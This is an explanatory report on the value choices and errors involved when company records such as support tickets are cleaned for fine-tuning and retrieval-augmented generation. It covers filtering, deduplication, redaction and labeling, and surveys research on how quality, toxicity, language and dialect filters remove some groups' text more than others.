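# Value choices in cleaning company data for fine-tuning and retrieval

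## What is decided when company data is cleaned for an AI model, and by whom?

Companies that want an AI system to answer customers or staff usually take a language model that a developer has already trained, mostly on web text, and adapt it with their own records, such as support tickets, call transcripts, manuals and policies. The developer's training, which is the first and largest stage, is called pretraining. Some companies then train the model further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Others leave the model unchanged and let it search a collection of company documents, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before either, someone cleans the records by discarding some, merging copies, masking names and marking which answers were good. These choices determine whose words and which facts the finished system will rely on, although the work is usually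 treated as housekeeping.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning changes those weights. The training software takes a customer's message and the reply the company wants, calculates how probable that reply is under the current weights, and adjusts them slightly to make it more probable. It repeats this for thousands of pairs. Because each pair changes a great many weights by a small amount, no single weight holds a single ticket.

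A RAG system keeps the records outside the model. Software splits the documents into passages ("chunks"), computes a list of numbers that reflects each chunk's meaning (an "embedding"), and stores the chunks and their embeddings in a searchable index. When a question comes in, the software computes its embedding, finds the chunks with the closest embeddings, and adds those chunks to the model's input. The model then uses them to answer the question.

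The difference matters most when a record turns out to be bad. A team can delete a document from an index, and the next answer will not use it. The technical-support team at AFIR, the Romanian agency that administers European rural-development funds, uses a RAG assistant. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) reports that repairing about 1,000 damaged chunks in each of its database tables took minutes. Three of the 13 industry practitioners interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues, 2025) gave easy updating as a reason for choosing RAG.

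A bad training example has already changed the model's weights by the time anyone notices it. In *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) report an illustration from an interviewee who works on decentralized AI. If someone fits a straight line to a cloud of points, one per person, and then deletes one person's record, the line still gives a prediction for that person. This is a problem where the law grants a right to deletion. A company can retrain from an earlier copy of the model without the bad example, if it kept the copy and knows which example to leave out.

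Fine-tuning and retrieval can overlap. Mușetoiu also fine-tuned the embedding model, which does the searching in the AFIR system, on 4,835 pairs made from tickets. The right ticket then appeared among the first ten results for 85% of test questions, up from 66%. For formal documents, the same measure fell from 88% to 85% and recovered only after a second round of training on both kinds of text. Deleting one of those tickets from the search index would not remove its effect on the embedding model.

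### One batch of tickets, step by step

AFIR's software began by collecting 21,346 resolved support tickets from the groups that look after the agency's applications. The choice of what to collect determines whose problems count as the organization's experience, and here it left out requests that were never resolved. It also determines which fields count. Technicians at AFIR often wrote only "solved" in the resolution field and attached the actual fix, a script of SQL database commands, as a note. Once the software fetched the notes as well, the share of kept tickets containing SQL rose from about 0.7% to about 9%. Until then, the collection was missing the most valuable part of the technicians' work. In interviews by Brehme and colleagues, a practitioner at a banking-software firm named as a separate difficulty the choice between collecting everything the company has and collecting a narrow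 subset.

The next step is text extraction, which sets the wording that every later step treats as the record. Mușetoiu first tried a small vision model on scanned workflow diagrams, but it produced plausible flowchart content that wasn't in the image. The agency went back to a conventional text-recognition program, which reproduced the text faithfully but out of order. Phone calls are harder still, because the software also has to identify who was speaking, and a mistake can attribute a customer's guess to the company. *From Transcripts to AI Agents* (Pachtrachai, Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues, 2026), which describes assistants built from recorded calls in real estate and specialist recruitment, lists swapped speakers and broken-off sentences among the usual faults.

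Filtering data means deciding which records are worth keeping. AFIR dropped password resets and delegations by subject line and category, then sorted the remaining resolution texts into useful ones, workflow logs and rubber stamps. Pachtrachai and colleagues had a language model grade every utterance by the company's employee and kept only transcripts that scored above 0.8.

Deduplication involves deciding how much weight a repeated event should carry. AFIR removed duplicates from its training pairs. The call-transcript project used a method with a similar effect. It tagged each surviving call with topics, then picked calls one at a time, always taking the one that added the most topics not yet covered. Under that rule, the fiftieth call about the same fault adds nothing, however many customers the fault affected. The resulting collection covers a broad range of topics but loses the information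 about how common each one was.

Redaction determines which details about which people reach the system. AFIR replaced 64,701 identifiers with placeholders such as "user" or "project code", in 81% of its tickets. The assistant's answers improved because it drafted templates instead of copying an earlier applicant's real values. It still gave out a technician's full name during a test, because the list of terms to mask covered usernames but missed names in ordinary prose.

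A label is the judgment attached to an example, such as "good answer" or "resolved", which the model learns to reproduce. Support systems already label conversations "closed", but closing a conversation is not the same as solving the problem. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) make this point about a referral-program support agent at T-Tech in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, and they track repeat contacts separately for that reason. They also tested whether past replies by human operators were fit to imitate. The company's knowledge base and customer records fully supported 74.8% of the 8,680 factual claims in 2,760 replies, and only 54.8% of the replies contained no unresolved claim or question. About half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete. An operator's reply can therefore be true and still train a model to assert things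 it cannot check.

Cleaning company data also involves deciding which workers the model should imitate. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes the rollout of an assistant that had learned from the conversations of successful support workers. Someone first had to decide what made a worker successful. The assistant was given to more than 5,000 support workers, and productivity rose by 15% on average, with the largest gains among novices.

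Finally, the team trains the model on the records or indexes them, and even the way it splits them into chunks affects the results. AFIR used chunks of 1,024 characters. In 73% of the 1,362 tickets with executable SQL, the script landed in a different chunk from the description of the problem, so a search could find the problem without the solution. Mușetoiu then changed the software to return the whole ticket whenever one of its chunks matched. On 27 such tickets, the share of key identifiers from the real solution that appeared in the assistant's answers rose from 46% to 83%.

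The simplest summary of cleaning is the retention rate, the number of records kept divided by the number that went in. AFIR kept 15,073 of 21,346 tickets, or about 71%. The rate can also be calculated for each group of records, and a group's rate may differ widely from the overall rate. Suppose a company starts with 9,000 tickets in English and 1,000 in Spanish, and keeps 6,750 and 250 of them. Its overall retention rate is 70%, but the rate is 75% for English and 25% for Spanish. Mușetoiu gives AFIR's overall rate but doesn't break it down by office or kind of applicant.

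### Errors and value choices

Some of these decisions can be plainly wrong. AFIR's software collected candidate usernames for masking from structured text such as workflow logs. Two common Romanian words that served as field labels in those logs looked like usernames, so the software added them to its dictionary. The masking step then blanked them out everywhere for eleven days, damaging about 3,000 chunks, until one of the damaged passages came up in a search. This defeated the team's own purpose, and nobody would defend it. A simple rule prevents a repeat by treating any "username" that occurs in more than 1,000 of the 15,073 tickets as an ordinary word.

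Unlike the masking fault, the rule that dropped the password resets worked as its designer intended. These tickets are clutter for technicians who want precedents for repairing a database, but they might be the most useful part of the collection for an assistant that serves portal users. Whether to keep them is a value choice, a decision that favors some people, aims or standards over others and that accuracy alone cannot settle. A workable test is whether a better measurement would end the disagreement. A more careful count of the tickets would have exposed the masking fault on the first day, but no count can settle whom AFIR's assistant should serve.

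In practice, a single cutoff can both correct errors and impose a preference. Pachtrachai and colleagues justify their 0.8 cutoff by the state of the recordings. Low-scoring transcripts tended to be fragmentary or contradictory, and removing garbled text is about as close to pure error correction as filtering gets. But only one component of the score measures whether the employee's statements fit what had come up in the conversation. The other, "Appropriate Response", covers politeness, professional tone, clarity and completeness, and the grading model applies it without regard to factual correctness. A curt but correct answer can therefore score lower on it than a courteous but wrong one. The cutoff thus favors one manner of speaking as well as removing garbled text, but the configuration file would show only the number 0.8, not the preference behind it.

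### Who makes the decisions

*Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (Qian, Reif and Kahng, 2024) reports interviews with ten people at Google who worked on data for the company's own language models. Data quality was the top priority for all ten, but they had no shared definition of it. All of them judged data by looking over examples in a spreadsheet. "I'll read the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle," one said. Most also wrote custom code for their own analyses. They knew that this let them see what they expected to see, and they assumed that their colleagues had better methods.

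Responsibility for checking the data was also loosely assigned. One model developer in the Google study assumed that the data team had fixed everything, and looked at the data only if the trained model behaved oddly. Someone who worked on the pipelines said that subsets of data came from scattered teams and that "nobody really reviews it because you can't." These practices are from at least two years ago, at a company that builds models with enormous datasets, and they apply to an insurance firm's ticket archive only by analogy.

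Between April and June 2026, Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in nine organizations, in fields including telecom, industrial automation and data services. Individual teams were responsible for a data source, a model or a check, but no role was responsible for the chain connecting them. A defect could therefore pass through several stages that each looked correct before it showed up in the model's behavior. The interviewees also described using data collected for another purpose, without anyone having defined what "good" data would mean for the new one. Support tickets fit this description, since staff write them to get a problem dealt with.

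Both interview samples consist mostly of technical staff. The Google participants built tools, models or evaluations. The 2026 group was mostly engineers, architects and researchers, though it included a product owner, a quality lead and a data manager. Nine of its 16 members worked in automotive or other safety-critical AI. Neither study shows how a head of customer service or an HR manager would make the same decisions, or whether anyone consults them.

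In a study by Brehme and colleagues, 13 practitioners, again people directly involved in building RAG systems, scored the importance of a dozen requirements on a ten-point scale. Privacy and data protection averaged 8.9 and answer quality 8.7. Ethical considerations and bias came last at 5.6, though scores varied widely, with two companies above 8 and three at 3. Two interviewees had not thought about the matter. Most of the systems were still prototypes, and some companies may have meant to consider it later, after the documents had already been chosen.

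### When models judge the data

When there is too much data for people to read, teams use a model to go through it. An engineer interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues described this process for road scenes, where human annotators mark lanes in laser scans. The team trains a first model on the annotations, runs it on the whole dataset, and looks for sequences where the model's output differs strongly from the human label. The team treats these as probable labeling mistakes, has them redone, and trains again.

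The method finds occasional mistakes in far more data than people could review. It works less well on mistakes that annotators make consistently, because the first model has learned them too. Gopinath and colleagues call this circularity, because the model judging the data was trained on the same kind of data. The problem looks worse in customer support. If a company's staff had wrongly refused one type of refund for years, a model trained on their replies would accept every refusal and flag the one employee who correctly granted the refund.

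Language models that grade text raise a similar but less direct worry, since they may not have been trained on the company's records. For their call transcripts, Pachtrachai and colleagues relied on earlier research in which such graders agreed well with humans, but AFIR's experience is a reason for caution. Mușetoiu had a very large model compare the assistant's answers with what human technicians had done, and the model flagged hallucinations (made-up content) in 60% of cases. A person then read 20 of the verdicts and found that the grading instructions penalized the assistant for proposing a fix when the technician had carried one out, although AFIR had deliberately built an assistant that only proposes fixes. The 60% figure came almost entirely from the unstated assumption that the assistant should carry out fixes itself. After the instructions were corrected, a person checked 21 verdicts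 and found about 76% of them sound.

The judge can avoid this circularity by checking replies against something outside the data. Stoianov and colleagues did this at T-Tech, where a model splits each operator reply into single claims and looks for support in the knowledge base and the customer's records. Editors and developers review the claims that fail and decide whether to change the documentation, the system's access to records or the rules for replying. This keeps the model from approving a habit merely because it is common. But it also makes the written policy the standard, so a reply that rightly departs from a bad policy still counts as unsupported until an editor sides with the employee who wrote it.

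### Teams without data specialists

Support, HR, legal and operations staff increasingly build their own AI tools, but research on how they choose and clean the data is scarce. In the trade press, Tilo's *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (2026) covers the risk of such tools reaching sensitive company information without guardrails. The closest academic study is *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026), which looks at 87 educators who built 214 chatbots on a platform that requires no programming. Thirty-six of the bots reached end users. The study examines the instructions and the testing, but not data cleaning.

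An invented case in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for how people and AI agents should exchange messages, shows what a non-specialist's data decision can look like. An employee at a 500-person organization asks the HR chatbot whether parental leave covers adoption, and the policy document doesn't say. The chatbot sends the HR team a question with three ready-made answers (same as for a biological child, different, or case by case). Someone picks one, and the software saves it to the knowledge base so that the question never comes up again. The proposal presents this as a good use of thirty seconds, but whoever happened to answer the message has also set leave policy.

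Requiring a second person's approval would slow the process down. *CHOIR* (2025), a chatbot that maintains shared documents for university research labs, lets any member suggest an addition from a conversation and sends it to a manager, who edits or approves it. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), written for an experiment at the physics laboratory CERN, is stricter. It would allow only approved sources into the assistant's index. Experts would give each document a type and a period of validity, retire or mark whatever a newer procedure replaces, and keep a log of changes. Particle physicists and HR departments both have reason to care which version of a procedure people read, but the CERN plan assumes experts have time to tag documents, and it was still a proposal when it appeared.

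The decisions also remain when staff describe the cleaning in plain language and a model writes the code. *PrepBench* (2026) tested models on data-preparation requests drawn from real practice challenges. The best model, GPT-5.1-Codex (since superseded), produced correct code for 54.9% of the requests as users might phrase them, and for 85.3% once the researchers had removed the ambiguities. Ambiguity therefore accounted for about 30 percentage points of the shortfall. A newer model will write better code, but if nobody has specified whether a reopened ticket counts as one ticket or two, it still has to check with the user or guess, and the table will look clean even if it guesses.

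Non-technical staff sometimes get a say after the fact. At T-Tech, professional assessors of support quality reviewed 674 of the agent's answers and found faults an engineer might have missed, such as ignoring a customer's frustration. The developers turned the review into 14 yes-or-no checks. For training, they kept the ten that the agent failed in more than 5% of conversations and significantly more often than human operators did. This rule excluded any fault that was equally common among the operators.

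### Settings that nobody on the team chose

Software vendors make many of these decisions through default settings. If a team uploads documents to OpenAI's document-search service without choosing how to split them, the service cuts them into chunks of at most 800 tokens (word pieces) with an overlap of 400, according to OpenAI's *Vector Stores*. Whether a rule and its exception end up in the same chunk then depends on settings that OpenAI picked for customers in general.

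A different default did more harm at AFIR. Nobody had set the maximum length of the model's input, so the serving software used its default of about 4,000 tokens and silently cut off the beginning of anything longer. The beginning held the assistant's rules of conduct and the documents that the search had ranked first. For weeks the assistant ignored its instructions and once answered in the wrong language, and the team blamed a weak model. The symptoms disappeared when Mușetoiu set the value explicitly. The setting was an error by any standard, and it wasted a good deal of careful document selection.

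The default settings in cleaning tools are harder to classify. NVIDIA's *Heuristic Filtering*, part of the documentation for its data-cleaning toolkit NeMo Curator, covers more than 30 ready-made rules. One drops any document with fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, and another drops any document that is more than 15% numbers. The technical reference, NVIDIA's *stages.text.filters.heuristic_filter*, traces many of the thresholds to Gopher, a language model from 2021, and to C4, a web collection that Google cleaned for pretraining. It gives no source for the 50-word minimum. So a good part of the toolkit consists of judgments that people made about web pages while preparing text for pretraining, and anyone can now apply them to support tickets.

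Filters designed for web pages can remove useful support tickets. "Card declined abroad, PIN works at home, please help before Friday" is a useful complaint, but at eleven words it falls below the minimum length. A ticket made up largely of order numbers and error codes could exceed the limit on numbers. The rule that looks for common English words recognizes them only in lowercase. This is meant to remove text with too many capitals, but it also removes tickets from customers who type in capitals. Another rule, on symbols and punctuation, is marked as intended for English text only.

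NVIDIA advises users to look at the distribution of scores before they filter anything, and warns that other languages may need different settings. A team that follows this advice will learn how many of its documents fall below a threshold, but not necessarily whose documents they are. The sample code for checking a finished run prints the share of documents kept overall. A team that wants that share by language, region or type of customer has to think of this itself and write the extra code.

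## What do quality, language and toxicity filters remove?

A filter scores each record and keeps or drops it based on the score. NVIDIA's 50-word minimum is about the simplest case, since the score is a word count. Other filters estimate how likely a text is to be English, how abusive it is, or how closely it resembles writing that someone considers good. Most of what researchers know about the side effects of filtering comes from web pages collected for pretraining, where a filter may process billions of documents that nobody will read.

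### How each kind works

Length rules count words, lines or sentences. The developers of Gopher kept documents of 50 to 100,000 words, the same limits as in NVIDIA's toolkit, according to Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*. They also dropped a document if one repeated line made up more than 30% of it. Such rules are fast but ignore meaning, so they suit only the kind of text they were designed for. One rule for computer code keeps files in which 15% to 65% of the characters are letters, and it would remove many books. Developers still borrow ready-made rules. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes cleaning both English and Indian-language text with word-count rules from NVIDIA's toolkit.

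A word-list filter removes any text that contains a forbidden term. C4, for example, excludes every web page that contained even one entry from a public list of obscene words. Other developers later warned that such lists also remove legal and medical pages, so a health insurer that copied the list might lose customers' questions about their own bodies. Word lists are still in use. *From Data to Device* (2026), which is about a German model for phones, describes removing profanity with rules and word lists.

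Language identification usually works from short sequences of characters. The software returns a probability for each language it covers, and the developers choose a cutoff. C4 kept only pages with at least a 99% probability of being English. Dolma, a later collection, used a 50% cutoff, which still removed 61.7% of web pages. Albalak and colleagues note that a low cutoff keeps more text in minority dialects but also lets in more text in other languages. The software can also mislabel text in a common language as a rarer one. Dagbani has about a million speakers and little presence online, yet *FineWeb2* (2025) reports two terabytes of text labeled as Dagbani, most of it English and German.

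Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have marked as abusive, then estimate the probability that a new text is abusive. Albalak and colleagues report that models pretrained on filtered text produced less toxic text but became worse at recognizing toxicity. That would be a problem for a company that wants its assistant to recognize threatening messages and refer them to a person.

Quality filters usually compare web pages with texts that developers consider good, such as Wikipedia articles. Developers train a small classifier to tell these reference texts from random web pages, then score each page by the probability that it belongs with the reference texts. The scores therefore depend heavily on which texts the developers choose. Albalak and colleagues report that when researchers ran a copy of GPT-3's quality filter on high-school newspapers, those from wealthier, better-educated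 and more urban areas scored higher. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a classifier that used questions and answers as its reference and marked well-written news articles as poor, possibly because they weren't in that format. GPT-3's developers kept some low-scoring pages at random, which reduces the filter's effect.

A language model can also grade texts directly from written instructions, as in the project that selected call transcripts with a 0.8 cutoff. But in *FineVision* (2025), a project on training data that combines images and text, selecting examples by model-given scores generally did no better than using all of them. A reward model is a more specialized grader, trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. It gives each new answer a score, which developers use to train other models and can also use to choose fine-tuning examples.

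### A web recipe applied to support messages

In *MobileLLM-R2*, a recipe for a small model meant to run on phones, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) at Meta keep a document only if it has between 50 and 100,000 words and gets an English score of at least 0.65 from fastText, a fast text classifier. They apply these limits to pretraining data from a pool of more than 15 trillion tokens. A length limit of this kind can remove fairly few web pages. In *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web text, a 50-word minimum removed 8.65% of the documents.

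Support messages are often much shorter. The eleven-word complaint about a declined card would fail this rule too, while a 60-word message making the same complaint with a greeting and some background would pass. A company whose customers mostly write from their phones could lose most of its support messages this way.

The effect of the language rule is harder to predict. If a customer writes half in English and half in French, the classifier might return 0.6 for English and 0.4 for French. The rule then removes the message, although a bilingual employee could answer it. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) found that language filters can remove English pages connected with non-English-speaking regions from web collections in a similar way, because they assume that a page has only one language.

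Joining all the messages in a conversation before counting would keep many of the short ones, but it would favor long conversations. A problem that an employee solved in two lines would still fall below the minimum, while a dispute that lasted weeks would pass, so the company would train its model disproportionately on cases that went badly.

Filters designed for web pages also remove some subjects more than others. Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. The share of pages that Gopher's rules removed ranged from 19% for law to 47% for women's fashion. The gap between regions was much smaller, with the rules removing 26% of pages linked to Northern Europe and 31% of those linked to Eastern Asia. The researchers read pages from heavily filtered subjects and found that those with low English scores tended to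 list product names and specifications, which are also common in an online shop's records.

### Seven filters on the same web text

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested which people disappear from a collection when developers filter it for harm or quality. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used software to find people's names in the text and match them to entries in Wikipedia and its database, Wikidata, which supplied gender and origin. Each sample contained about 128,000 such mentions on average.

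The researchers sorted the mentions into four groups: Western men, Western women, post-colonial men and post-colonial women. "Post-colonial" here includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They then ran two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality classifiers, and calculated how much of the text naming each group these filters removed. One quality classifier used Wikipedia as its reference, and the other used OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

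| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene-word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
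| Quality, OpenWebText as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The obscene-word list removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women, against 2.3% for Western men. Its most frequent matches included "sex", "porn" and "nude". Across the word lists and toxicity classifiers combined, the occupation removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, which wasn't among their most common occupations in the unfiltered text. The most frequent matches for the HateBase list, intended to catch hate speech, included "slave", "blacks" and "married to".

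Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters against harmful text consistently remove more text about women than about men. Their table supports this for the obscene-word list and two of the toxicity classifiers. But Perspective's removal rates for the four groups are nearly identical, and the HateBase list removed slightly more text about post-colonial men than about Western women.

The quality filters removed far more text than the obscene-word list, and they removed more of the text that named men than of the text that named women. Women accounted for about 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. The table's rates imply that their share falls to 21.2% after the obscene-word list and rises to 24.7% after the OpenWebText filter. A team that checked only its offensive-word lists would miss the larger shift.

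The quality filters also did not work as toxicity filters. The one based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those flagged as harmful by the word lists or toxicity classifiers. The Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the flagged ones. The toxicity classifiers also disagreed with one another, and profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged. Harmful advice in polite, fluent prose could pass all seven filters and be discovered only when someone tests the finished model.

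The people in this experiment are named in the text rather than its writers, and are well known enough to have a Wikipedia entry. In a support archive, their counterparts would be the employee or neighbor a customer complains about. Whether a filter drops the customer's own messages depends more on how the customer writes.

### Dialect

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar, used by many Black Americans. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 12 collections of pretraining text. A classifier identified AAL in 0.007% of the documents in RedPajama, a general-purpose collection, and in 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

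C4 exists both with and without its obscene-word filter, so the filter's effect is easy to calculate. The filter cuts the number of AAL documents by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, but the whole collection by only about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million.

Deas and colleagues also compared 16 newer filters, including language, toxicity and quality classifiers. They took web documents that the dialect classifier gave at least an 80% probability of being AAL, and an equal number that it assigned to White Mainstream English, the variety usually called standard. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL documents lower scores on average and so were more likely to remove them. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference, which is surprising because Wikipedia's writing is formal.

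The 37% drop and the comparison of 16 filters are rough estimates because both rely on the same classifier, which appears to mislabel many texts as AAL. Three AAL speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 texts from C4 and found recognizable AAL features in only 23% of those the classifier had labeled AAL with at least 90% probability. Many of the labeled texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so some of the 37% drop may be the loss of keyword spam. The word list also removed many texts that the readers considered stereotyping or unsuitable for a language model to produce, which was part of what its designers wanted.

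Reward models, which could grade a company's conversations before fine-tuning, raise the same question. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American Language and repeated the test. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the rewrite. The average drop was 4 percentage points and the largest was 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

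One prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored the refusal higher when the prompt was in mainstream English, but scored the answer with a PIN higher when the prompt was reworded as "What my partner iPhone PIN?" If a company used such a model to select training examples, a 4-point drop in accuracy would mean roughly one more wrong choice in every 25 for customers who write this way.

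Mire and colleagues also compared the scores reward models gave to the same text in African American Language (AAL) and mainstream English. With machine translations, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher. With 2,365 pairs written or translated by people, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAL version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Awkward translation could therefore explain part of the apparent bias. But the human-written texts lacked the prompts that reward models normally receive, so that comparison is also imperfect.

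*Not Safe for All* (2026) separates the effect of dialect from that of typing errors in a different setting, the text filters that guard image generators. Rewriting prompts in dialect grammar substantially changed the filters' detection rates, while a comparable amount of random typing errors hardly changed them. Indian English was an exception, with almost no effect. A company can't assume that a result for one variety of English holds for another, and would have to test the varieties its customers write.

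### How small losses add up

Suppose a company has 10,000 customer messages, 1,000 of them from people writing in their second language. It applies three filters, for length, language and quality. In this invented example, each filter keeps 70% of the second-language writers' messages and 90% of the rest.

After the first filter, 700 second-language messages and 8,100 others remain, so the second-language share has fallen from 10% to 8%. The second filter leaves 490 and 7,290, a share of 6.3%, and the third leaves 343 and 6,561, a share of 5%. After *k* filters, the share is 0.1 × 0.7ᵏ divided by (0.1 × 0.7ᵏ + 0.9 × 0.9ᵏ).

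The company has kept 6,904 of its 10,000 messages, or 69%. This is close to AFIR's overall rate of 71%, and nobody would find it alarming. The loss among second-language writers becomes visible only when someone measures retention by group, starting before the first filter. A later check can miss much of the loss because filters may be ordered to remove as much text as possible early on, which *From Data to Device* describes as a way to save computing time. In the example, someone who checked only the last filter would find 147 lost messages from second-language writers, when the real number is 657.

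The calculation assumes that each filter removes the same proportion of whatever reaches it. If all three filters removed the same messages, 700 would remain and the share would stay at 8%. Real filters probably overlap partly, like the toxicity classifiers that gave the same label to some sentences but not to others.

### The case for filtering, and a result against it

Raw web text contains a lot of rubbish. The most common 13-token sequences in the Pile, another pretraining collection, were mainly repeated characters, including a string of dashes that occurred 11 million times. Some popular collections have also contained illegal material. Computing time is expensive, and when developers can afford to train on only part of the web, choosing the better part helps. Developers who remove toxic text can also expect their model to produce less of it.

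Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filtering when computing time is no longer the limit. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl. An English filter kept 28.2% of the text, a repetition filter 45.3%, and a filter for common English words 50.4%. A combination of these and similar rules kept 13%, and a full pipeline with deduplication and a quality classifier kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the same text.

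The tests measured how well the models predicted text from three other collections: C4, a set of educational pages and a set of synthetic texts. For the smallest model, with 15 million weights, most of the five filtered versions beat the unfiltered text however long training lasted. For models with 330 million weights or more, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five, even though the test collections were relatively clean.

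The researchers also deliberately added junk text. Documents with their words in random order hurt small models but helped larger ones, probably because "France" and "Paris" still appear near each other in a scrambled sentence. Sufficiently large models seem able to learn from messy text without it interfering with the rest of what they learn.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that a model trained on all of Common Crawl unfiltered would overtake one trained on a filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, around 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They expect filtering to remain important when computing power is short. They also expect false statements to harm models of any size, because a model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. In a brief check of four subjects, they found far more documents supporting the correct answers to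 exam questions than contradicting them, which may be why leaving the web unfiltered did little harm.

### Applying this to a few thousand tickets

Mohri and colleagues trained models from scratch and didn't study fine-tuning, in which a company adds a few thousand examples to a finished model. The closest evidence comes from small public fine-tuning sets. In *Data filtering methods for training language models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) trained a Russian language model to sort texts into categories, using three sets of 2,337 to 49,123 examples. They removed examples whose labels looked wrong and measured whether the model improved.

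Two methods flagged examples for removal. In the first, a model trained on three quarters of the data flagged an example in the remaining quarter if it confidently predicted a different label. The second flagged examples that a model kept getting wrong over ten rounds of training. With both methods, removing the flagged examples usually worked better than removing the same number at random.

Even so, cleaning beat the full dataset only once. On the smallest set, the first method removed 35% of the examples, and the score (F1, which runs from 0 to 1) rose from 0.644 to 0.658. A handful of answers could account for that gain, because it comes from a single run on a test set of roughly 290 examples. On a set of 8,524 sentences labeled "acceptable" or "unacceptable", both methods lowered the score. The ten-round method removed 1,234 examples, and 1,160 of them came from the rarer "unacceptable"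 class.

A model has trouble learning rare examples even when their labels are correct. In an archive full of wrongly refused refund requests, an automatic search for mistakes could therefore remove the few requests that employees correctly granted.

There is little reason to use thresholds set for web pages on company data. Albalak and colleagues expect quality filters to be less useful for text from a single specialized field than for web text, and a company's archive usually consists of such specialized text. The group results come from web pages and public test sets, so we can't infer from them which groups would lose out at a particular company. An OpenWebText filter that removed more text about men than about women from Common Crawl might remove more text about women from a bank's complaints.

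Losses from repeated filtering compound in a dataset of any size, but they do more harm when a group has few documents to begin with. If 40 of 1,000 tickets come from one group and three filters each keep 70% of that group's tickets, about 14 are left. Those 14 may not cover all the problems the group reported. In a RAG system, a larger model can't make up for the loss, because the search can't retrieve tickets that are no longer in the index.

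The most useful lesson from the pretraining work is probably the distinction between messy text and false text. In a fine-tuning pair, the customer's message is only the input. Clumsy grammar there doesn't make the reply worse, and it resembles what the finished assistant will receive. But the model learns the mistake from a wrong reply, and this problem is fairly common. T-Tech's records fully supported only about three quarters of the factual claims in its operators' replies.

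This is a reason to be strict about whether replies are correct and lenient about how customers write, though nobody seems to have tested this combination on company data. The call-transcript project did this in part by grading only what the employee said, but a low grade still removed the whole conversation, including the customer's words.

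## What is lost when duplicates and personal details are removed?

Cleaning can remove a correct, well-written ticket because it resembles another, or remove parts of it because they identify someone. There are good reasons for both removals, since repeated text can distort training and personal details can leak. But they can also discard useful information, such as how many customers reported a problem and sometimes a name, a date or an address.

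### Three ways to find duplicates

Exact deduplication finds texts that match character for character. The software computes a short fingerprint (a "hash") of each text, which is always the same for identical texts, and keeps one text per fingerprint. This is fast and almost never removes the wrong text. But if two copies of a message differ by even a ticket number or a stray space, the software keeps both.

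Fuzzy deduplication also catches texts that are nearly the same. A common method, MinHash, breaks each text into overlapping runs of words. *FineWeb2* uses runs of five. The similarity of two texts is the number of distinct runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Comparing every pair directly would take too long, so the software gives each run a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest for each text. The probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals their similarity. Repeating the process with other sets of random-looking numbers gives a short signature for each text.

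Each document's signature in FineWeb2 has 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. For a similarity of *s*, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or 92% for *s* = 0.8, 56% for 0.7 and 5% for 0.5. The threshold is therefore gradual, and one pair of documents can count as duplicates while another pair with the same similarity does not.

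Settings like these give odd results on company records. The message "Card declined abroad, PIN works at home, please help before Friday" contains seven runs of five words. If another customer sends the same message with "work" instead of "home", five of those runs change. The two messages then share two of twelve distinct runs, a similarity of 0.17, so the software will almost certainly keep both. Two versions of a 1,000-word refund policy that differ only in the number of days allowed have a similarity of 0.99, so the software will remove one of them, which may be the current version.

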